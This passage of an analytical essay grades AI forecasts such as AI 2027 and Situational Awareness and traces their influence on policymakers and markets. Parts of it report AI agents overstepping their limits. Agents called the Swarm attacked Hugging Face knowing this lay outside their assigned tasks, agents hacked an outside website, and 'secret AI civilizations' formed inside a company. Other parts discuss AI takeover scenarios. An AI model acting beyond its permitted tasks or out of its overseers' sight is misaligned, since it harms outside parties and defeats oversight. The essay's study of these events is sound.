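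Scenario sets and argument maps offer critics even less to refute, because their authors don't claim that any one future or answer is right. Critics can still point out a missing future or a badly drawn connection, and authors can accept such corrections without giving up a thesis. CFG's reviewers changed the ending of its arms race this way. But authors can also answer almost any objection by adding another branch, until the map is too large to use and still commits them to nothing. CFG could give critics more to dispute by stating a probability that the future will resemble at least one of its five scenarios. A critic who thought the figure too high would then have to describe the futures that CFG had missed.

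## How dated predictions in essays and scenarios have held up

titotal could test whether the model behind *AI 2027* made sense, but not whether its dates were right. Several well-known texts about AI are now old enough for readers to compare them with what happened. Single scenarios feature most in this record, because they make the most dated claims.

### A story of 2026 from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a history of AI from 2022 to 2026, for a workshop on imagined futures. Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that assumption, and so on. He complained that most authors write stories backwards, deciding how things will end and then arranging events to get there. He aimed for the most realistic trajectory he could manage, though he admitted he'd had to "make a bunch of stuff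 up" to get enough detail.

On the *AI 2027* site, Kokotajlo and his colleagues cite his story as evidence of his forecasting skill and list its main successes. He predicted that language models would reason step by step in words, that companies would get better answers by spending more computing power on each question, that training a model would cost $100 million, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. Scott Alexander listed some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Two events came sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. The export controls came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and an AI system first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

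The fullest grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), covers 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader's own totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, which leaves two predictions unaccounted for. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. The grader thought a decline was unsurprising for an author who wanted to get the general direction right. Kokotajlo's method would also produce a decline, since each year's story assumes that the earlier years went as written.

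The grading wasn't entirely independent. According to *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far*, the grader changed several scores after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Lifland didn't check every prediction and doesn't endorse every score. Kokotajlo assessed the story himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

It's hard to say how good 19 out of 35 is. Kokotajlo didn't attach a probability to each event, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check his calibration. A count of hits also gives surprising and obvious predictions the same weight. Predicting export controls in 2021 was impressive because few people expected them, but a prediction that AI models would keep getting larger would have been nearly worthless.

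### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues again worked forwards from the present. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They aimed for accuracy but called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

They reached the race ending first. They then added the slowdown branch, which went through several versions, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. By Kokotajlo's 2021 standard, they wrote this branch at least partly backwards from its ending, so it mostly shows that they could think of a way out. Neither ending is due yet, so all the grading so far covers the story before the branch.

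### Calculating the pace

The team published its first grades in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For quantities, it asked how fast reality was moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means exactly on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. The simplest way to calculate this is

pace = actual progress / predicted progress

over the same period. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems. The best score was 72 percent when the story began, and the story had it reaching 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5 percent, so the pace was

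(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 0.19

This was one of the story's worst results, and other forecasters also expected too much. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median participant in a survey of 421 people predicted a score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the best score reached was 80.9 percent.

Overall, the team put the pace at about 65 percent. It grouped the 15 predictions into categories before averaging them, because seven were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. The method the team chose made its story look less accurate than a simple average (75 percent) or the median (84 percent) would have. An outsider's assessment from the previous autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It judged that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. A month's delay that soon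 after publication is a pace of roughly 80 percent.

Some grades depend on what counts as the prediction. METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the team's timelines model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team had shared, which contained an error. The first figure is a fairer test of the model, but the graph is what many readers saw.

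The grade for uplift, how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, is harder to interpret. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that its pace of 17 percent was so low mainly because the team had changed its mind about the starting point. The scenario predates METR's publication of a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The team later concluded that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year, so the grade showed little progress even though uplift had grown. The AI Futures Project suggested that this might make the grade unfairly harsh. The grade is fair as a score of the published numbers, but it is a poor guide to how fast uplift was growing.

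Readers can use the pace to adjust the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, which moved its adjusted dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Readers can keep correcting a detailed scenario in this way after its original dates slip, which is an advantage over a vague one.

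### From behind schedule to ahead

By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70 to 90 percent and used 75 percent as their main figure. But they had also dropped two groups from the list of predictions: the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from faster progress.

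Their biggest error was about public attention. In the scenario, AI becomes more prominent in a particular opinion survey, but the actual survey showed no increase. The authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since people did seem to be talking about AI more. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) trusted the survey over their impression, because people who work on AI mostly notice others who care about it. One of the authors agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey. Another option raised in the discussion was to leave public attention out of the calculation, since AI doesn't improve faster when more people know about it. That makes sense for a forecast of AI capabilities but would be wrong for a grade of the whole scenario, which also includes claims about society.

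Grades for the story's events are less precise. In February the team judged most of them on track, but called one passage an easy prediction because it described things that were already true when the scenario came out. The story also predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The team listed a possible counterexample, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but couldn't decide how much users had provoked it. By August the AI Futures Project considered the section on mid-2026 more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

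The top American company's lead was also smaller than in the story, at no more than two months instead of three to nine. This error may matter more than a late benchmark score, because a company two months ahead of its rivals has much less room to slow down than one nine months ahead. The slowdown ending therefore looks harder to reach.

One volunteer has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions. After about a year, 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four were behind. Another 13 showed only early signs, and nine could not yet be tested. The success rate is 51 percent of all the predictions, or 87 percent of the 31 with a clear verdict. The volunteer also found that capabilities tended to arrive later than predicted and security developments earlier. For example, in spring 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws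 by itself, something the scenario had placed in early 2027.

By November, METR had studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined score. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup, which implies that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup this large by November.

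Uplift had been the team's weakest category in February, but a closely related quantity was now ahead of the scenario. The new estimate covers only one company. METR's public version also omits the evidence for its conclusion that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

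Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also changed their own forecasts a lot. Their timelines lengthened during 2025 but had shortened again by April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system good enough to replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. After METR's report, all of them thought that AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought that people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about their progress.

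### Likeliest dates and median dates

Readers often took the title of *AI 2027* as the authors' central estimate of when AGI would arrive. Alexander had tried to prevent this at launch by subtitling his introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo and colleagues tried again in November 2025 by adding a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal year. Even careful readers confused the mode with the median. One forum commenter wrote that the story was faster than the authors' mode, and was told that it was faster than their median.

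The three August forecasters differ in how uncertain they are, and Lifland's forecast best shows why a mode and a median can be far apart. Lifland and colleagues reported that he gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent by October 2070. The first date is less than three years before his median and the last is four decades after it, because progress can be delayed almost indefinitely but can't happen before the present.

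Writing a story by the forward method can produce dates even earlier than the mode. Suppose a story has three stages, and each independently takes one year with probability 50 percent, two years with probability 30 percent, or four years with probability 20 percent. A writer who chooses the most likely length for each stage gets a story that lasts three years, which has a probability of 12.5 percent. The most likely total is four years, with a probability of 22.5 percent, because any of the three stages could be the one that takes two years. The median is six years, twice the length of the writer's story, since the chance of finishing within five years is 48.5 percent.

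In 2021, Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI was about 2029, but in the story he wrote about the years ahead, AI took over in the unfinished chapter on 2027. He still presented the story on the EA Forum as his median future.

This difference also means that grading the story's dates can be an unfair test of its authors. If events move at 75 percent of the story's pace, the story's dates are wrong, but authors whose medians were later may have been about right. If everything in the story had happened on time, readers would have praised the authors for an outcome they had thought would probably take longer. A fairer test would score the probabilities the authors published alongside the story.

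These probabilities were not always clearly defined. Until August 2026, some members of the team were forecasting what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down, while the project's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns. The team has since agreed to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government pause delays AGI, the delay will not count against their forecasts.

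### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is a thesis-driven essay that also makes dated predictions. It mainly recommends that the American government treat AI as a matter of national security. In mid-2026, a scorecard on the EA Forum, also called *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of the essay's main predictions.

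| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms each contribute about a threefold gain a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of the essay |
| Open-source models fade, and secret algorithms give America a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Open |
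| The American government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion happens between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The grader's fifth verdict was "open", partly because nobody had shown AI doing research independently from start to finish. By November, METR was attributing most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. The deadline is a year away, so "open" is still the right verdict, but Aschenbrenner's prediction looks considerably better than it did in June.

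Three successes and one failure is a good score, but the failure is important because it bears on Aschenbrenner's advice about secrecy. He wanted AI companies to guard their algorithms and models as national secrets, which makes most sense if rivals can't easily reproduce them. The scorecard put the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the best American ones. A commenter replied that this gap was still large enough to make an arms race urgent. The grader conceded that the verdict depends on how one reads the claim, and promised to change it if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Aschenbrenner could be right about investment and benchmarks and still be giving bad advice about secrecy, so graders of a thesis-driven essay should ask which predictions its recommendation depends on.

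The scorecard left out revenue, on which the essay was behind. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate that March was $60 billion. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would take about four months to go from $60 billion to $100 billion. *AI 2027* had set a lower target, $18 billion for its leading company by the end of 2025, and OpenAI beat it with about $20 billion.

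### A book without dates

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much harder to grade. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard ones, as when an amateur playing a top chess program can predict who will win but not which moves the program will make. They think the outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is an easy call, while its timing and the exact route to disaster are hard ones. They therefore give no date and present the book's story of an AI takeover as an illustration, not a forecast.

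This reason is coherent but leaves little to check. The claim in the title is conditional, so it can't be tested unless somebody builds superintelligence. If somebody does and humanity survives, the claim is false, but if it is true, nobody will be alive to confirm it. Readers can test some of the steps in the argument, such as the claim that training gives AI systems aims their developers never intended. There is already evidence of unintended behaviour, but people who think such faults can be fixed would also expect to see it before the fixes arrive, so it does little to show which side is right about extinction.

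### How much a record is worth

Essays and scenarios can be graded only if their predictions have dates, but graders still have to choose which claims to count. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard notes that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, and that the strategic claims it leaves out may matter more. Publishing a fixed list of predictions and grading all of them can limit this problem. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, does this with roughly ten predictions a year. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 (48 percent) were fully right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The fully right share for Kokotajlo's 2021 story was 54 percent. The comparison doesn't show who forecasts better, because the two sets may not have been equally difficult.

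A long list of predictions can also contain much less evidence than it seems to, because many of them depend, like the AI results in the 2022 forecasting tournament, on how fast AI improves in general. If *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 15 quantities that the team graded are worth 1.9 independent predictions, and the volunteer's 53 are worth 2.0. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably substantial.

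Readers also tend to hear about the forecasters who were right. If 50 people publish detailed forecasts and each has a 5 percent chance of looking impressive by luck, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. Kokotajlo's 2021 story attracted graders partly because it had done well. Nobody seems to have collected the other forecasts from that year and graded them by the same rules. One reader wondered whether the best-informed AI enthusiasts of 2021 would have found the story fairly ordinary, in which case some of the credit would belong to them as a group. Forecasters who were wrong do get graded if they are prominent enough. Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast of AI timelines was about right on spending and the price of computing, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was closer to 200 percent.

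This objection doesn't apply to *AI 2027* in the same way. It was famous, and the American vice president had read it, before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out, so people would have graded them even if they had failed. Its record is therefore better evidence of forecasting skill than the 2021 story, although it covers less than two years.

Skill at predicting the next two years may also have little bearing on forecasts of catastrophe. The 2022 tournament found no significant link between the two. In the 2025 survey described by Epoch AI, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. People can also agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Their timelines for AGI are far apart,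 largely because Erdil thinks benchmark scores are a poorer guide to AGI than Lifland does.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar objection to the November forecasts. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often expect a different obstacle, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, which the report doesn't address. Likewise, a writer who expected AI to progress rapidly and be harmless could have made every quantitative prediction in *AI 2027* and received the same grades.

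A good record should still affect a reader's estimate of the risk if the risk depends on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave median probabilities for an AI catastrophe this century of 10 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent with slow progress. A reader who accepts these figures and thinks the two speeds equally likely would put the risk at 6 percent. If the reader then decides that the record so far is three times as probable under rapid progress as under slow progress, the chance of rapid progress rises to 75 percent and the risk to 8 percent.

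## What governments and markets did with essays and scenarios

Officials and investors often have to decide what to do about a text before anyone can check its predictions. Influence on a government has roughly five levels: officials read a text, cite it, use it in planning, put its ideas into a bill, and enact them. None of the essays and scenarios below has clearly had its ideas enacted, and for most of them it is hard to be sure whether officials used them in planning or put their ideas into a bill.

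### Scenario sets in government planning

The British government's own scenario set is the best candidate for an example of scenarios used in planning. The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. In the foreword to the June 2026 update, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that officials across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies, but she doesn't name a policy that changed as a result.

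The lack of an example is only weak evidence that the scenarios changed nothing. A successful stress test may stop a bad policy before ministers announce it, and departments seldom publish their drafts. But outsiders then have to rely on the office that made the scenarios to tell them whether the scenarios had any effect.

The office left out any action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies in each scenario. Suppose a department wants to test a programme that retrains office workers. In Slow Burn, AI displaces few of them, so the programme is mostly unnecessary. In Augmented Growth, the economy creates many new roles and the programme does well. In Transformation Economy, AI pushes people out of most tasks, and in Take-Off it outperforms experts at virtually all mental work, so retraining for another desk job achieves little in either scenario. The department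 learns that its programme depends on new jobs appearing, but it doesn't learn how likely that is.

Because the five stories leave out British policy, a reader who expects the government to act will be too pessimistic if they treat the stories as forecasts. The office makes this condition explicit in one of its key findings, that AI could cause serious and even existential harm "without government intervention".

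McLean wants the five scenarios to become a shared baseline for the whole government. This would stop departments from planning for incompatible futures, but if they all test their plans against the same scenarios, they will all overlook the same dangers. The office partly addresses this by encouraging policy teams to write more specific versions for their own fields.

CFG's *The future of AI* recommends the same kind of stress test using its own five scenarios, each of which has two endings. In one ending of "The Plateau", researchers strip the safeguards from a freely downloadable AI model, and criminals use it to attack shops and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An official who read only this story might want to pass the ban early. In another scenario, "Big AI", the United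 States moves towards restricting open models, and a few companies end up controlling the technology. The ban looks risky in that scenario, while better cyber defences would help in both. CFG's introduction doesn't name a government that has tested a policy this way.

### Readers of *AI 2027* in office

Vice President JD Vance said in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025) dates the episode to 21 May 2025. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117* praised Vance's remarks and told readers to write essays, since the vice president might read them.

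The scenario describes a race with China that makes it hard to stop, but plenty of people in Washington worried about such a race before the scenario came out. Vance's answer shows that he had read *AI 2027* but is little evidence of whether it changed his mind. A year later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), an attitude that leads to human extinction in the scenario's race ending.

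In June 2025, less than three months after *AI 2027* appeared, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a House committee that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that he didn't mention the scenario in his opening statement, though the timing might suggest that it influenced the bill. He played a clip from the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which an army of machines fights the last humans, and called it a wake-up call for Congress. He also cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI.

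Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a witness at the same hearing, recalled seeing a popular book about machine learning on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during his New Year speech in 2018. Beall took this as a very clear sign that China's leaders were serious about AI. He may have been right, but the book is weak evidence because its presence on the shelf doesn't show that anyone had read it.

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In his five-minute talk, reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. His main evidence was a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by about a thousand OpenAI agents calling themselves the Swarm. The agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

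Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency, since METR had been able to investigate only one of several such incidents and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also asked that AI companies use a smaller share of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it, and suggested 10 percent as an example.

The testimony was a short essay that argued for a thesis, although its author is best known for a scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario may have helped him get the invitation, but he was also a former OpenAI employee who had resigned partly because he lost confidence in the company, and the subcommittee had a recent incident to ask about.

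### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, proposes a more direct use for single scenarios. It suggests that anyone with a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether any country, company or person could gain by acting differently. Unlike scenario planning, which explores many possible futures, scenario scrutiny starts with one plan and looks for the point where it fails.

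Some proposals turn out to have no content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find they can't describe what anybody would do. Others rest on a bad analogy. Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but a writer who continues the story has to explain what happens when AI can also do the new jobs. A plan to beat China to AGI may leave out what the United States would do with its lead. A plan for a treaty may not account for the fact that the countries signing it had been racing each other and will look for ways to cheat.

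The test can also show that a policy misses the main problem. The team imagines that Congress has made AI companies strictly liable for harm, and then follows the events of *AI 2027*. The leading company has an AI system it doesn't trust and a Chinese rival two months behind. It can continue and risk losing control of the system, or stop and lose the race, and liability law barely affects that choice. Supporters of liability could answer that the law is meant for deliberate misuse, or that it solves only part of the problem, and the team accepts both answers. For modest policies like this one, the team suggests asking how much the most likely scenario would have to change before the policy made a difference.

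The team's best example comes from writing *AI 2040*, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team then realized that a robust agreement would require each country to check what the other was doing, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So it added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The team says that writing out the plan also changed its current policy priorities. This is a documented case of a scenario changing a policy, although the policy was the team's own.

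Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and authors can write a plausible success story for 95 percent of the good ones and half of the bad ones. A proposal that passes then has a 66 percent chance of being good, while one that fails has a 9 percent chance. If skilled and motivated authors can get 80 percent of bad proposals through, passing raises the chance only from 50 to 54 percent. The team makes a similar point about construction contracts, where a firm should have to submit a blueprint and calculations with its bid, but submitting them doesn't entitle it to the job.

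The AI Futures Project admits four costs:

- A story doesn't show which events its authors are confident about or which ones the argument needs, so readers may get stuck on minor details.
- A busy official can read a list of principles much faster than a scenario.
- Writers may become more confident because they have been concrete, while remaining confused about whatever they skipped.
- Writers may rely too heavily on one story and choose policies that work only in that future.

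The team thinks the last of these may be the biggest, partly because people overestimate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail. Its remedies include supplements, outside reviewers and more scenarios with different starting conditions. The last remedy resembles the approach of the British government and CFG.

A commenter on the proposal objected to the assumption that countries follow their incentives. The commenter argued that if Xi insulted Trump on television, American policy might change sharply even though neither country's interests had changed. The team allows for actors who behave irrationally, provided the writer explains why. But a writer could use this to make almost any plan succeed, by having a leader act wisely at the right moment.

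*AI 2040* applies the team's method in full. In the story, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. They spend a decade cautiously solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible. According to Rodriguez and Cox, even this slowdown would involve economic growth roughly doubling every year. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo argued that people without a plan should take the test too, by describing how they expect humanity to muddle through. He suggested the result might look like *AI 2027*.

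In *AI 2040*, the same team wrote both the plan and everyone's response to it, which makes the test easier to pass. The test would be harder if someone who doubts that China would sign the deal wrote China's side of the story. The team's tabletop exercises do something like this by giving each player a role with its own goals.

Some American politicians have since asked for parts of the plan in *AI 2040*. In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. But arms-control treaties have relied on inspections for decades, so Khanna could easily have reached the idea without the plan.

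### Short warnings and a long book

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Governments have cited it more conspicuously than any other thesis-driven text. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament.

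The statement gave no argument, so officials could learn from it only that these people were worried. That was still useful, because many of them made money from the technology. The statement's effect is harder to judge. Britain announced an international summit on AI safety about a week later, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement, and the official account of their meeting had already mentioned existential threats.

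In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made companies report on the training of their most powerful models. An order like this belongs on the fifth level, but it had many causes. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and one of Biden's aides told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

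*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much fuller case and asks for much more, an international halt to work on superintelligence. It came with endorsements from several former American officials. A year after the book, on 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill with a similar aim. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy humanity.

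The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people or modifying their own functions. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

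The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some allies also had reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

The bill's aim is close to the book's, but that isn't much evidence that one led to the other. Anyone who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone might propose a ban, whatever had convinced them. Roll Call's report doesn't mention the book. It quotes Sanders's argument that companies whose leaders admit to losing control shouldn't make their products more advanced.

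### What moved Congress in September 2026

Several things happened within a few weeks that could each explain why members of Congress began to talk about extinction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 4 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill, and Reuters reports another case of OpenAI agents hacking an outside website |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warns on X that AI could kill everyone |
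| 14 September | The Senate returns from its summer recess |
| 23 September | The sponsors unveil the text of the bill, during the week of Xi's state visit |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo testifies to the Senate |

Coxon had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Several current employees agreed in public, including Evan Hubinger, who had written *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. That essay is long and makes careful concessions, but a few sentences on social media got Congress's attention. Giving up his equity made Coxon's warning more credible as a report of what he believed, though it couldn't show that he was right.

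*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. One Republican wanted a special session. Others promoted a select committee on AI or a bipartisan bill, already introduced, to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. A senior Democrat on one committee, however, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

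Coxon's warning can't have caused the decision to propose a ban, because Sanders and Casar had announced it at least four days earlier. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, suggests another influence, two essays about the Hugging Face attack that had caught Sanders's attention. In one, Dwarkesh Patel described three successive "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. In the other, Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack for METR, wrote that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. Sanders responded by calling for a pause and a permanent ban. The essays seem to have had some effect on him, but they were interpreting a real event, and he had already called for hearings about it.

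Irwin's article also reports that, just before Coxon's warning, requests for hearings on the attack had been unsuccessful and no committee in Congress seemed to be planning one soon. Kokotajlo testified less than four weeks later. This suggests that the insiders' warnings helped, but the Senate had also returned to Washington in the meantime, which would have made a hearing easier to arrange.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Sanders spoke at a Washington conference on AI legislation on 15 September, and that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act when he unveiled the bill. The midterm elections were six weeks away. Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates had to start talking about the subject now. The election campaign gave Democrats a reason to promise action in 2027,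 but it also kept members of Congress away from Washington, where they would have had to vote on it.

### The Citrini memo

Investors can act much faster than legislators. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Substack, an essay written with the investor Alap Shah. It opens with a statement that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". The rest is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38 percent.

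In the story, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents. They spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The unemployed spend less, and well-paid borrowers who had always been reliable begin to default on their mortgages. Businesses use AI to write their own software instead of renting it, so software companies owned by private equity firms can't repay their loans. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power and doesn't circulate among consumers, a condition the memo calls "Ghost GDP".

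The memo also describes AI's effect on intermediaries. AI makes it so easy to build a delivery app that dozens of competitors appear, offer drivers 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee and destroy the profits of DoorDash, America's largest food delivery company. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, took this to be the memo's main argument. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) presents the loss of office jobs as the main argument. Two attentive readers disagreed about the story's main warning, which would be less likely with an essay that stated its thesis.

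On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7 percent (822 points). Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Krugman compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners despite occasional announcements that it was fiction. Citrini's label evidently didn't prevent alarm either. In *People are getting fake news on their phones*, Lichtenberg (2026) worried that the scenario could turn into fact as people passed it on.

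Shah, who co-wrote the scenario, also stood to gain if readers believed it. According to Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?*, he confirmed that his hedge fund had bet against businesses it expected AI to disrupt. He may have sincerely expected that disruption, but the bet gave him a reason to make the story frightening.

### How much of the fall did the memo cause?

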